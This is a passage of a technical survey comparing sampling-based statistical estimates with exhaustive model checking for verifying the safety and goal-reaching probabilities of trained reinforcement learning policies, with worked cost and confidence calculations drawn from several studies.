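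RARE also balances the real start states against the archive. Let ψ be the average E of the start states, kept between 0.2 and 0.8. A start state gets the weight (1 − ψ)(R̂ + ε_p) and an archived state gets ψ(R̂ + ε_p), so training shifts towards archived states as the policy improves from the start states. The probabilities in the paper do not add up to 1, and the split between the two groups depends on how an implementation normalises them. With two start states, 151 archived states, equal regrets and ψ = 0.2, dividing every weight by the overall total gives the start states only 5% of the runs. Normalising R̂ + ε_p within each group before applying the factors 1 − ψ and ψ gives them 80%.

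In a Racetrack example, DQN reached the goal from the start line with probability 0.5, Go-Explore with 0.65 and RARE with 0.74. On the three maps in the main comparison, RARE did better than the baselines on Maze and Hansen-bigger, and about as well on River. In a MiniGrid task with a door and moving obstacles, neither DQN nor DQN with prioritised replay ever found the goal. Go-Explore did, but reached it with a lower probability than RARE.

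These averages include only the trained agents that could reach the goal. A method that scored 0.8 in two of ten training runs and never reached the goal in the other eight would average 0.8, ahead of a method that scored 0.7 in every run. If failed runs counted as 0, the averages would be 0.16 and 0.7. The published averages therefore measure how well successful agents perform, not how often training succeeds.

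Gros and colleagues measured the effect of the regret estimate by removing it and training again on a version of Maze with a slippery alley that limits even the best driver. Without the estimate, the network spent too much of its training in the alley and had a lower return and goal-reaching probability. Because they designed this map to bring out the effect, the result shows that the mechanism works but not how much it contributes on ordinary maps.

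Restarting from saved states resembles importance splitting, but here the restarts are used for training. The share of these runs that crash is not an estimate of the crash probability from the start line, because the program chooses the restart states for their difficulty and does not correct for this.

### Confidence as a training signal

Evaluation stages pass only the estimate to the training algorithm, without its uncertainty. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) also uses the uncertainty. It requires that a run satisfy a safety property with probability at least p_req, and that the learner's confidence in this be at least c_req. The learner optimizes return only to the extent that its confidence exceeds c_req, and otherwise focuses on safety.

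The confidence comes from a Bayesian calculation that treats every satisfaction probability as equally plausible at first. After s satisfying runs and v violating ones, the plausible values follow a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and v + 1. The confidence c_sat is the share of this distribution above p_req. The weight of the return in training is

λ = max(0, c_sat − c_req) / (1 − c_req)

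and the weight of the safety cost is 1 − λ.

The network learns by an evolutionary strategy. In each round, the program creates 20 slightly altered copies of the network, simulates one run with each, and moves the weights towards the copies that did better. One experiment uses p_req = 0.85 and c_req = 0.98. If all s runs so far have been safe, the confidence is 1 − 0.85^(s+1). After the first round it is 0.967, which is below c_req, so λ = 0 and only safety counts. After the second it is 0.9987, and λ rises to 0.94.

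Belzner and Wirsing compared this with a simpler rule that ignores uncertainty, replacing c_sat with the observed share of satisfying runs and c_req with p_req. In a task where an agent had to stay close to a randomly moving particle without touching it too often, the simpler rule was more cautious than required and earned a lower return. The formulas suggest this is because, if the true probability is 0.90, the simpler rule sets λ to about 0.05/0.15, or a third, however many runs confirm the value. With the Bayesian rule, confidence approaches 1 as runs accumulate, and so does λ.

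The calculation treats all runs as if they came from one policy, but the network changes throughout training. If 60% of the first 10,000 runs are safe and the network then improves to 95%, the overall share of safe runs reaches 85% only after another 25,000 runs. Similarly, a recent decline can be hard to detect after many safe runs. Belzner and Wirsing therefore also froze the network every 1,000 training runs and tested it separately. In the particle task, some networks still violated the requirement in these tests.

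The separate test stops as soon as the confidence that the requirement holds, or that it does not, reaches c_req. The paper requires the rates of false approvals and false rejections to stay below 1 − c_req, here 2%, but the stopping rule does not guarantee this for a given policy. A policy that is safe with probability 0.90 meets the requirement of 0.85, but the test rejects it as soon as two of the first three runs are unsafe. This happens with probability 2.8%, and later runs can add to the false rejections. The 98% confidence applies to policies drawn at random according to the initial assumption, so the error rate for a particular policy can be higher.

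### Sampling inside a shield

None of these methods prevents crashes during training, and RARE deliberately trains the agent in dangerous states. A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and substitutes a safer one if the risk is too high. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies, one to earn reward and a backup policy to stay safe. The shield determines the probability that the agent will ever enter an unsafe state if it takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. If this probability is below a threshold ε_t, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

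The thresholds for all steps add up to at most ε, the total risk the designer accepts. Whether behaviour is unsafe may depend on the past, as in a submarine game where the player must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG handles such rules by adding a small automaton to the state to track past events, so that a violation is again an unsafe state to avoid.

The shield can obtain the risk in three ways. If the transition probabilities are known, an exhaustive model checker computes it. If they are unknown, the shield estimates them from counts of observed transitions and applies exhaustive or statistical model checking to the estimated model. The shield can also learn the risk directly as a value function, without model checking. The deep learning version uses DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a network to predict how the environment will respond. Before each action, the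 shield simulates many short futures inside this model and uses the average predicted violation as its estimate of the risk.

The shield needs many samples because each step gets such a small share of the permitted risk. If ε = 0.05 for a run of 100 steps, each step gets 0.0005. The shield would need about 6,000 simulated futures without a violation to show with 95% confidence that one action's risk is below that. The chance of wrongly approving an action adds up over the steps, and keeping the total at 5% would take about 15,200 futures per step, or 1.5 million for the whole run. A shield that simulates far fewer futures can still reduce violations, but it can't give this guarantee.

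RECREG's main safety theorem also appears to omit part of the risk. It states that if the backup policy's risk from the start is below ε, the shielded policy's total risk is at most ε. But suppose ε is 0.05 and the first step carries an unavoidable risk of 0.049. The shield hands this step to the backup policy, and the risk does not count toward any of the thresholds. If the shield then approves 99 actions that each have an immediate risk just below 0.0005, the total risk is about 0.095. The argument in the proof supports a limit of 2ε, so a designer who wants a limit of 0.05 could set ε to 0.025.

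In environments small enough to store every value in a table, Goodall and Belardinelli found that RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost all cases, but sometimes fell short in the larger ones. With known transition probabilities, it earned more reward than another exact shielding method on four tasks. On one of these, its measured safety was 0.951, below the required 0.96, which they attribute to measurement error. Averaged over five training runs in the submarine game, the deep version of RECREG earned higher returns than two other safe learning methods and kept the violation rate low. Its risk estimates can be no more accurate than the learned model.

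### Feedback from an exact probability

The method by Gross gets its feedback from exhaustive checking. A large language model reads the formal model and the requirement and writes the weights of a small policy network without gradient descent. The model checker Storm then computes the probability that the policy satisfies the requirement. If the probability is too low, the language model edits the weights using that probability, up to 200 reachable states with the network's chosen actions, and one simulated run.

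In 23 of 24 experiments, the network already met its requirement when Storm first checked it, so there was nothing for the feedback to repair. In the remaining experiment, a taxi had to complete two jobs and never carry a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel. An earlier step, which corrected the network using a list of optimal actions, had raised the share of states in which it chose an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4%, but had reduced the probability of meeting the requirement from 1 to 0. One round of feedback restored that probability to 1. A single repair is little evidence of how reliable the feedback is, but the failure shows that a network can choose optimal actions in most states and still fail its requirement over a whole run.

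The first sampled run would have exposed this network, because it never satisfied the requirement. Approving the repaired network by sampling would have been harder, because Gross required a probability within 0.0001 of the optimum. Supporting that at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. Exhaustive checking was practical because the largest model had only 16,496 states.

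### The best of twenty checkpoints

Whatever feedback the training uses, the engineer usually saves several versions of the network, called checkpoints, and keeps the one with the best estimate. That estimate tends to be too high, as in the earlier example of 100 saved networks, and the bias grows when each network is tested on fewer runs. If 20 checkpoints each have a true probability of 0.80 of reaching the goal, and each is tested on 100 runs, the highest estimate will be about 0.87 on average.

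A confidence interval from the same runs does not correct this. The Clopper–Pearson interval lies entirely above 0.80 if at least 89 of the 100 runs succeed. The chance of this is 1.3% for a given checkpoint and about 22% for the best of the 20. In that case, the engineer would report, with nominal 95% confidence, that the policy is better than it is.

Fresh runs of the chosen network give a valid interval, which is 0.774 to 0.824 if 800 of 1,000 succeed. The engineer can also reuse the old runs by dividing κ by 20. For a checkpoint with 87 successes, the resulting interval is valid but not very informative, because its lower end falls to about 0.74.

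Choosing the checkpoint with the highest estimate is still sensible. If one checkpoint had a true probability of 0.90 and the other 19 had 0.80, the engineer would pick the best one about 80% of the time.

Evaluation stages produce the opposite bias in weak regions. If all 550 cells of a track have a true value of 0.80 and each estimate uses 385 runs, the lowest estimate will be about 0.74. EID would give this cell extra training, and its next estimate would probably be close to 0.80 even if the training had changed nothing. To find out whether the extra training helped, an engineer should therefore compare the cell with one that had an equally low estimate but got no extra training.

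Evaluating a policy on fresh runs does not remove the bias from reporting only the best of several trainings. The policy from the luckiest training may really be better than the others, and fresh runs will then confirm that, but someone who trains a new policy with the same method should expect an average result. To estimate that average, researchers have to repeat the training with new random seeds and report all the outcomes.

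## The cost of sampling and of exhaustive checking

Testing a chosen network on fresh runs, repeating the evaluation in stages and covering maps with hundreds of start cells all multiply the compute needed for a single estimate. Sampling calls the network at every step of every run, so the number of calls is the number of runs times their average length. Exhaustive checking calls the network once for each state that the policy can reach, however many runs would pass through that state.

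### Enlarging the track

In their 2022 article, Gros and colleagues measured how the computational effort of sampling grows with the size of the model. They enlarged Barto-big by replacing every cell with N × N cells, for N from 1 to 5. This keeps the track's shape but expands the grid from 30 × 33 to 150 × 165 cells and raises the number of states from millions to almost 150 million.

For each size they trained five networks with similar returns and estimated the goal-reaching probability from every cell, with ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05 as before. The scaling study took 158,377 processing hours. If these are single-core hours, the study would have taken about five and a half months on the 40 cores of the five virtual machines.

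The average run time per cell grew linearly with map size, while the number of runs barely changed. The number of runs was expected to stay steady, since its formula doesn't contain the number of states. Each run took longer because a car needs more steps to cross a finer grid. The number of runs varied more between networks than between map sizes, so the noise could hide a small trend. The study also covers only one track shape.

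As N grows, the computing time for a whole map rises much faster than the time for a single cell, because the map for N = 5 has 25 times as many cells as the one for N = 1. Sampling is easy to spread over many processors, and Gros and colleagues relied on this.

### Why half-trained networks take longest to test

Gros and colleagues also saved networks at several stages of training, after 5,000 to 25,000 training runs for N = 1 and 30,000 to 45,000 for N = 2. The time DSMC needed per cell first rose with training and then fell, a pattern they call easy-hard-easy and also found at the other sizes.

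The pattern comes from the factor p(1 − p) in the normal approximation, which gives about 38,416 · p(1 − p) runs for ε = 0.01. The table also includes run lengths, assuming a crash after 5 steps and an arrival after 30.

| Network | Goal-reaching probability | Runs | Average steps per run | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely trained | 0.02 | 753 | 5.5 | 4,100 |
| Half trained | 0.5 | 9,604 | 17.5 | 168,000 |
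| Well trained | 0.98 | 753 | 29.5 | 22,200 |

Testing becomes easier at the end of training only if the stopping rule adapts to the results. With the 9,701 runs that Clopper–Pearson requires in advance, the three networks would take about 53,000, 170,000 and 286,000 steps, so the best network would take the most steps to test. With a sound method and a fixed number of runs, testing therefore does not necessarily take fewer steps as training succeeds. A pilot sample can provide part of the reduction in steps that an adaptive rule gives.

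Testing a barely trained network takes few steps only if the car crashes quickly. A run in which the car stays parked lasts all 10,000 steps. If a policy parks the car in half of its runs, 9,604 runs take about 48 million steps, nearly 300 times as many as for the half-trained network in the table.

The same effect appears within a single map. For N = 3, Gros and colleagues compared a poor network with a good one, cell by cell. Near the start line, the poor network almost never reached the goal, and testing it took less time than testing the good one. In the first bend, its results varied widely, and testing sometimes took ten times as long or more.

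The average return is a poor guide to how much effort a network takes to test. Testing networks that earned half of the highest return took roughly as much effort as testing well-trained ones, though the effort varied more. A network can earn half of the highest return by always succeeding from half of the cells and always failing from the others, and every cell is then easy to test.

### The time for one network call

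Gros and colleagues asked whether sampling is slower with a neural policy than with an ordinary program. The networks needed fewer runs than a hand-written controller, but the researchers warn against generalising from a single such controller.

Each network call took between 1 and 4 milliseconds, and building the network at the start took at most 6 milliseconds. They describe this overhead as negligible, but with 18,445 runs of 30 steps, the calls alone take between 9 and 37 minutes for a single start cell. Better code could probably reduce this time a great deal, because one call to their network involves fewer than 6,000 multiplications, which a modern processor can do in microseconds.

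### What exhaustive checking costs

Exhaustive checking of the same policy has three costs: the network calls, the memory for the chain and the numerical solution.

The number of calls depends on how much of the model the policy can reach. *COOL-MC* (2026), named after a tool that connects trained policies to the model checker Storm, examines a network that decides how many blood platelets a blood bank should order each day. A state records the weekday, the stock in five age groups, the pending order and whether the next event is an order or the day's demand. The full MDP has 1,684,220 states, but the chain under the trained policy had only 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions. The probability of running out of platelets within 200 steps was 0.029.

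Plain sampling would need about 108,000 runs to estimate this probability with ε = 0.001. At 200 steps each, the runs would take about 21.6 million steps, or more than 4,000 per state in the chain.

The saving is smaller if the policy draws its actions at random. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024), the chain contains every action to which the network gives a positive probability. Gross and Spieker checked three small games with policies trained by PPO, first taking only the most probable action and then including every action the policy could draw.

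| Game and property | Actions | States | Transitions | Probability | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cross the road | Most probable | 123 | 340 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Freeway: cross the road | Drawn | 496 | 2,000 | 0.7 | 11 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | Most probable | 8,192 | 32,768 | 0 | 146 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | Drawn | 40,960 | 270,336 | 1 | 1,313 |
| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | Most probable | 625 | 8,698 | 0.84 | 1.5 |
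| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | Drawn | 15,625 | 892,165 | 0.84 | 1,325 |

When the policies drew actions from their probability distributions, they reached as many states as the full MDP contains. Always taking the most probable action gives a smaller chain, but results for that chain may not hold for a policy that draws its actions. In Crazy Climber, a climber who always takes the most probable action never collides, while one who draws actions is certain to collide eventually. Drawing actions adds no such extra work to sampling, because a simulator follows one action per step in either case.

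Almost all of the time went into building the chain. Storm took 0.4 seconds to build and check the full Crazy Climber model without a network, compared with 1,313 seconds when the program had to query the policy in every state. Avoidance took 85 milliseconds per state with two layers of 64 neurons, and Crazy Climber took 32 milliseconds with two layers of 1,024, so network size was not the main factor. Handling the transitions probably took most of the time, since an Avoidance state has about 57 of them, compared with 7 for Crazy Climber. These figures are from 2024 and cover one implementation on a single machine.

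When each call to the policy is slow, the number of calls largely determines the running time. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the policy network with language models that read a description of the state and name an action. With a small reasoning model, building and checking a chain of 17 states took 15,276 seconds, or about 15 minutes per state. With a trained deep Q-network on the same task, it took less than a second. On a stock-trading task, building and checking the chain with the reasoning model did not finish within five hours.

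Sampling would be worse here, since even 9,701 runs of five steps would take more than a year at that speed unless the simulator stored the policy's answer for each state in a table and reused it on later visits. With the table, sampling never makes more policy calls than exhaustive checking, as long as the policy is frozen and depends only on the state. But the table grows with the number of states visited, so the simulator loses its main memory advantage.

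A Racetrack chain needs little memory because each state has at most two successors, one if the steering works and one if it fails. If a state takes about 100 bytes, including its description and transitions, a million states fit into 100 megabytes and 150 million into 15 gigabytes, just under the 16 gigabytes of the virtual machines in the scaling study. The full MDP needs several times as much memory because it contains the outcomes of all nine accelerations.

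The numerical solution usually takes the least computation. For a property with a limit of 200 steps, the model checker passes over the transitions 200 times, which takes 8.4 million multiplications for the platelet chain. Without a step limit, it repeats such passes until the values settle, which can take long if the policy can stay in a loop for many steps. Suppose a car drives in a loop and, at each step, leaves it for the goal with probability 1 in 10 million. The car is certain to arrive eventually, but a solver that starts from 0 and stops when a pass changes the value by less than 10⁻⁶ would stop after one pass and report almost 0. Solvers that compute a lower and an upper bound avoid this mistake, but they need more passes.

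### Where the costs cross

Suppose a policy drives for 30 steps per run, and the analyst sets the number of runs with the Okamoto–Hoeffding bound at κ = 0.05. The policy can reach one million states, and each network call takes one millisecond.

| Check | Network calls | Time for the calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from one start, ε = 0.01 | 553,350 | 9 minutes |
| Sampling from one start, ε = 0.001 | 55.3 million | 15 hours |
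| Sampling from 550 starts, ε = 0.01 | 304 million | 3.5 days |
| Exhaustive checking, all starts | 1 million | 17 minutes |

For a rough estimate from one start, sampling takes about half as many calls as exhaustive checking. With an error bound of 0.001 it takes 55 times as many, and exhaustive checking still gives a more precise answer. With runs of length L and S reachable states, the calls are equal when

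ε = √(L · ln(2/κ) / (2S))

which is 0.0074 in this example. For 10,000 reachable states the crossover is at 0.074, so exhaustive checking takes fewer calls for almost any useful precision. For 100 million states it is at 0.00074. The Clopper–Pearson count moves the crossover in favour of sampling, because it roughly halves the number of runs. A slow implementation of exhaustive checking does the same. At the 32 milliseconds per state measured for Crazy Climber, a million states would take about nine hours.

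Exhaustive checking has a large advantage when the analyst needs the probability from many starting states, because solving the equations once gives it for every state in the chain. Sampling requires a new set of runs for each starting state, and κ must be divided among the cells if the guarantee is to cover the whole map.

Sampling therefore saves less computation on the maps in the scaling study than on some other tasks. For N = 5, the track has about 13,750 road cells. Sampling 18,445 runs of 30 steps from each cell would take 7.6 billion network calls, while an exhaustive check would need at most one call for each of the model's 150 million states. Gros and colleagues did not time an exhaustive check of these networks, so it is unknown whether the chain would have fitted into memory or how long it would have taken to build. Their result is stronger for a single start state, where the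 computation needed for sampling hardly depends on the rest of the model.

Exhaustive checking also takes little extra computation when the model's probabilities change. If an analyst raises the steering noise from 20% to 50%, the policy's reachable states and chosen actions stay the same. Only the transition probabilities change, so the model can be solved again without further network calls, whereas plain sampling needs a new set of runs.

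### Large models, continuous states and long runs

A few extra features can make a model too large to check exhaustively. With three other cars on 550 road cells, there are about 91 billion combinations of positions, and storing an 8-byte probability for each would take more than 700 gigabytes, even without counting speeds. Each sampling step takes longer with more cars, but sampling stores only the current positions and speeds.

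An analyst also does not know the size of the chain in advance. Sampling time is easy to predict from the number and length of the runs, but building the chain may exhaust the memory after hours. An unfinished chain still gives bounds on the probability of success if the model checker treats the unexplored states first as failures and then as successes. These bounds are useful only if the policy rarely reaches the unexplored part.

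Exhaustive checking requires discrete states and actions, as Gross and Spieker note for their method. A robot arm whose joints can take any angle has infinitely many states. Dividing each of six variables into 100 intervals gives a trillion states, and the result applies only to this coarser model. Other researchers construct finite abstractions that enclose the behaviour of the continuous system, but Gross and Spieker note that these methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons. Sampling needs no discretization because it runs the continuous simulator directly.

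Exhaustive checking has the advantage over sampling when runs are long, provided the chain is small enough. In the platelet study, the expected time until the policy first orders 19 units is about 400 million steps. The model checker computes this by solving equations. A simulator would need 400 million steps for an average run, or more than four days at one millisecond per step. An estimate within 10% would take about 384 such runs.

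Sampling also needs many more runs when failures are rare. Storm computed that the best possible ordering policy runs out of platelets within 200 steps with probability 3.14 · 10⁻¹⁰. Plain sampling would need more than a trillion runs to estimate that value within 10%. The numerical solution takes no more passes for a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ than for one of 0.03. Importance sampling and splitting can reduce the number of runs that sampling needs.

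### Checking a policy with memory

A recurrent network seems to rule out exhaustive checking even on a small model. Its memory is a list of real numbers, so there is practically no limit to the number of combinations of model state and memory. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) combine the two methods for this case in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They train a recurrent network with PPO on tasks where the agent sees only part of the state, then extract a finite-state controller that imitates the network.

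A finite-state controller has a small number of memory nodes. The current node and observation determine the probabilities of the next action and the next node. The controller and the model together form a Markov chain whose states are pairs of a model state and a memory node. A three-node controller on a model with 520,000 states gives a chain of at most 1.56 million states, which Storm can solve.

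Hudák and colleagues estimated the networks' values by simulation, usually with more than 2,000 runs of up to about 600 steps, and computed the controllers' values exhaustively. The table gives the average values over ten trainings for the three tasks whose value is a probability of reaching a target. Each controller has three nodes.

| Task | Model states | Network, sampled | Controller, computed |
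|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The differences between the networks' sampled values and the extracted controllers' computed values combine sampling error with the loss from imperfect imitation. For one network with a value of 0.6, 2,000 runs give a 95% margin of error of about 0.02. Averaging over ten trainings reduces the sampling error, so most of the gap on the drone task probably comes from imperfect imitation. Simulating the extracted controllers as well is a cleaner test, because both methods are then applied to the same Markov chain. Hudák and colleagues did this and found that the sampled values were close to the computed ones.

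The computed value applies to the controller, so an operator who wants to rely on it has to deploy the controller instead of the network. Training took about 23 minutes, and extraction took 2 to 8 minutes. Checking time grows with the number of memory nodes, and it was up to six times as long with an alternative extraction method that produced larger controllers.

In another case from the study, computing many values at once matters more than precision. Hudák and colleagues looked for a single controller that performs well on a family of models, such as 3,200 variants of a drone task. An exhaustive tool searched the family for the variant on which the controller did worst, and training continued on that variant. Sampling each of the 3,200 drone variants with 9,701 runs would take 31 million runs per round. When they trained on randomly chosen variants instead, the network performed much better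 on those variants than the extracted controller did on the worst variant in the family.

Hudák and colleagues still found the policy mostly by sampling. Storm's simulator was too slow for training, so they wrote a new one that reads the model through Storm and runs hundreds of simulations in parallel.

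## What a sampled guarantee claims and what an exhaustive one claims

Hudák and colleagues found that the sampled and computed values of the same controllers were close. Even close values can support different claims, because sampling and exhaustive checking cover different things and go wrong in different ways.

### One policy, two claims

Take a trained network for Barto-small and a car at rest in one start cell. Suppose an analyst simulates 9,701 runs and 80 of them crash. The one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 0.0099, which supports this claim:

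*In the model of Barto-small with 20% steering noise, a car that starts at rest in this cell crashes within 10,000 steps with probability at most 0.01 if this network, with frozen weights, always takes its top-scoring action. The procedure behind this statement gives a false bound in at most 5% of its uses.*

Suppose an exhaustive checker computes 0.0081 for the same network. The claim is then:

*In the same model, with the same network and start, the car ever crashes with probability 0.0081, up to a small numerical error. The calculation also gives the crash probability from every other state the car can reach from this cell.*

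| Clause | Sampled claim | Exhaustive claim |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Frozen network, top-scoring action | The same |
| Model | Any program that can simulate a step | Explicit states and known probabilities, small enough to store |
| Start states | The one tested | Every state in the constructed chain |
| Property | Crash | Crash |
| Step limit | 10,000 | None |
| Result | At most 0.01 | 0.0081 |
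| Chance that the procedure is wrong | At most 5% | None from sampling, but numerical and programming errors remain |

The policy clause must state how the network's outputs become actions, because the weights alone do not identify the policy, as the two opposite results for Crazy Climber showed.

The analyst can remove the step limit from the sampled claim by accepting a slightly higher bound and lower confidence. If none of the 9,701 runs reached the limit, fewer than 0.03% of all runs do, with 95% confidence. Adding this share to the bound gives a crash probability of at most 0.0102 without a time limit. The error probabilities of the two estimates also add, so the confidence falls to 90%.

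### Two probabilities in one sentence

In "probability at most 0.01 with 95% confidence", the first number describes the car and the second describes the test. The 0.01 means that at most about 10 of 1,000 trips in the model end in a crash. The 95% means that a policy with a higher crash probability would pass this test at most 5% of the time. Meggendorfer and colleagues distinguish the randomness of a process, such as a coin toss, from ignorance about it, such as not knowing whether the coin is biased. More simulated runs reduce ignorance about the crash probability but do not change the probability itself.

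A bound on crash probability is incomplete without its confidence level, because the same data support different bounds at different levels. After 1,000 runs without a crash, the analyst can claim a crash probability below 0.0030 with 95% confidence, below 0.0046 with 99%, or below 0.0069 with 99.9%.

More than 5% of approved policies can violate the bound. Suppose developers submit 1,000 policies to a regulator, and 900 of them have a crash probability just above 0.01. Up to about 45 of these will pass. If 45 do, and the other 100 policies all pass, nearly a third of the approved policies violate the bound. The violations would be small, since a policy with a crash probability of 0.02 would practically never pass with 9,701 runs.

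### What only exhaustive checking can establish

A model checker can show that a crash is impossible by searching the chain for a path from the start to a crash. If none exists, the crash probability is exactly 0. The search doesn't use the probabilities' values, so the result holds even if the 20% noise figure is wrong, as long as the same outcomes are possible. In the four-state example, the driver that cuts the corner diagonally never crashes, whatever the noise level. Sampling can only bring the upper bound on the crash probability closer to 0.

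Exhaustive checking can also give a bound for every start state at once, because the highest value in the solution covers them all. Sampling can cover a finite list of starts by dividing κ among them, but it cannot cover every point of a continuous region.

Measuring how far a policy falls short of the best possible one also requires the full model. In the Freeway game, the policy that Gross and Spieker trained crosses the road with probability 0.7. Storm computed a best possible probability of 1.0 from the model without the policy, so the traffic does not explain the failures.

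These claims depend on an explicit model and a correct solution. Value iteration, the method behind mcsta, approaches the answer from below, so if it stops too early, as in the earlier slow-loop example, it underestimates the probability of a crash.

### Upper bounds by abstraction

A third approach gives a bound for every start in a continuous region. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group neighbouring states into polyhedra (regions with flat sides). For each region, an optimisation program finds the lowest and highest score that the network can give each action anywhere inside it, and these scores limit the action's probability. This produces a finite model whose transitions have probability intervals instead of exact probabilities. A model checker then resolves every remaining choice in the way that makes failure most likely,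 which gives an upper bound on the true failure probability from every state in the start region. If the intervals are too wide to be useful, the method splits the region and tries again.

The bounds can be far too high. In one test, where a policy must keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps, one setting with rectangular regions gave a failure probability of at most 0.63. Octagons gave a bound of 0, so the true probability is 0 and the 0.63 came entirely from the coarse grouping. For a car that must keep its distance from the car ahead for 7 steps, the bounds ranged from 0.031 to 0.62 depending on the settings. For a pendulum that must stay upright for 6 steps, the bound was 0.057 after about 70 minutes. These were typically the longest horizons that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours, and they treated only the policy as random, not the environment.

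For the pendulum, 52 runs from random starts without a failure would support a failure probability below 0.057 with 95% confidence. That probability is an average over the starts, so runs from a small part of the region could still fail every time. The bound by abstraction rules this out, but it takes much longer to compute and covers only a short horizon.

A bound of this kind has no error probability, but it is correct only if the mathematics and the code are. The paper's formula for an action's highest probability uses 1 − x where it should use x, the lowest score of each competing action, which is probably a misprint. For two actions with exact scores 0 and −3, the first has probability 0.953, but the printed formula gives an upper bound of 0.018.

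### What breaks a sampled claim

The 95% confidence level holds only if the runs were independent, came from one fixed policy, and were all counted. The reported interval can look normal even if one of these conditions fails.

A programming mistake can make runs dependent. If a simulator starts ten parallel processes with the same random seed, 10,000 recorded runs consist of 1,000 different runs, each repeated ten times. The normal interval is then about three times too narrow and contains the true value only about 46% of the time.

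On real hardware, the surroundings can change between runs. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) give the example of lighting that changes as the sun sets. They also warn against running trials until enough have succeeded, which is the same mistake as stopping a simulation when the interval looks good. They recommend writing a plan before the first trial that fixes the number of trials and the rule for choosing the starting conditions.

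Dropping runs that hit the step limit because they have no clear outcome can inflate the estimated probability of reaching the goal. Gros and colleagues evaluated a Minigrid policy that ran out of time in about half of its runs, and dropping those runs would raise the estimate from 0.49 to about 1.

If a policy changes after the test, the analyst needs to test it again, whichever method they used. Further training can make a policy worse in places, as it did near the start of Barto-big. Choosing the best of many tested policies also invalidates the interval, unless the analyst tests the chosen policy on fresh runs.

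### The simulator and the world

Neither sampling nor exhaustive checking can correct an error in the model. Racetrack's steering fails 20% of the time because its designers chose that number, but an engineer would have to measure the failure rate for a real car. According to Meggendorfer and colleagues, it is often unrealistic to assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly.

A small error in the noise estimate can greatly change the crash probability. In the earlier example of a ten-step route where the car crashes if it slips six or more times, the crash probability is 0.0064 at 20% noise and 0.0082 at 21%. At 25% it is 0.0197, about three times the value at 20%. Suppose the engineer tests the steering 1,000 times and it fails 200 times. The 95% margin is about 2.5 percentage points, so the noise could plausibly be between 17.5% and 22.5%, and the crash probability between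 0.0032 and 0.0116. An exhaustive checker can calculate the crash probability at exactly 20% noise to ten digits, but only the first digit is useful until the engineer takes more measurements.

Other errors come from things the model omits or shows differently, and their effect is hard to predict. Vincent and colleagues took five policies trained on simulated manipulation tasks and changed the colours of objects, walls or floors. They ran each policy 1,000 times with the original colours and 1,000 times with the new ones. Performance dropped sharply in two tasks and changed little in the other three, and there was no clear reason why colour mattered in some tasks and not others.

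Sampling has an advantage here because it does not need the model's probabilities. An analyst can run the trials on the real system, and the bound then applies directly to the conditions those trials sampled. However, someone has to reset the robot for each trial.

### Fifty trials on a real robot

Vincent and colleagues tested a robot arm that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It learned from human demonstrations rather than from rewards, as the Racetrack networks did, but the statistics apply to any policy as a black box. The robot succeeded in 38 of 50 trials with unfamiliar objects on the table, none of them red, and in 4 of 50 when a second red object was in view.

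For 38 successes in 50, the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.62 to 0.87. A user who requires a success rate of at least 60% needs only a lower bound. Vincent and colleagues give a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.641, so the robot meets the requirement in this setting. With the second red object, the lower bound is 0.035. The observed rate is 8%, so the policy clearly needs more training.

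Instead of Clopper–Pearson, they use a less common method that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the success count before computing the bound. This smooths out the jumps between whole numbers, so the bound has exactly 95% coverage and is on average as tight as possible. The disadvantage is that two analysts with the same data can get different bounds. For 4 successes in 50, the bound can fall anywhere between 0.028 (the Clopper–Pearson value) and 0.040. For 38 successes, the range is only 0.64 to 0.66.

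Fifty trials provide little information about rare failures. Even if all 50 had succeeded, the failure probability could still be as high as 0.058 at 95% confidence.

### Comparing two policies trial by trial

Developers often want to know only whether a new policy is better than the old one, which can take fewer trials than estimating both success rates precisely. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed STEP, a test that lets the developer check the results after every pair of trials. The developer first sets the maximum number of trials per policy and the permitted chance of wrongly declaring the new policy better, say 5%. STEP divides this allowance evenly among the possible looks. For each look, it computes in advance the probability of every pair of success counts, assuming the two policies are equally good, for a range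 of shared success rates. It then makes the set of results that end the test as large as the allowance accumulated by that look permits.

In one experiment, two versions of a towel-folding policy, saved at different stages of training, succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP would have detected the difference after 19 trials per policy, and two other sequential methods after 17 and 20. Setting the maximum at 500 trials instead of 50 delayed STEP's decision only to trial 23. Separate confidence intervals for each policy would not have shown the difference that early. With 11 and 18 successes in 20 trials each, the Clopper–Pearson intervals overlap, since the weaker policy's upper limit is 0.77 and the stronger policy's lower limit is 0.68.

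The 50 trials tested five starting conditions ten times each, so the result applies to those five conditions. A claim about towels in general would require trials with randomly selected towel positions.

When two policies have similar success rates, the test may not reach a decision. On a task of placing a carrot on a plate, the success rates were 59% and 68% in two versions of the environment, and none of the methods could distinguish them after 100 trials each. If those were the true rates, even an ordinary test after all 100 trials would detect the difference only about 38% of the time, and it would take about 350 trials each to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

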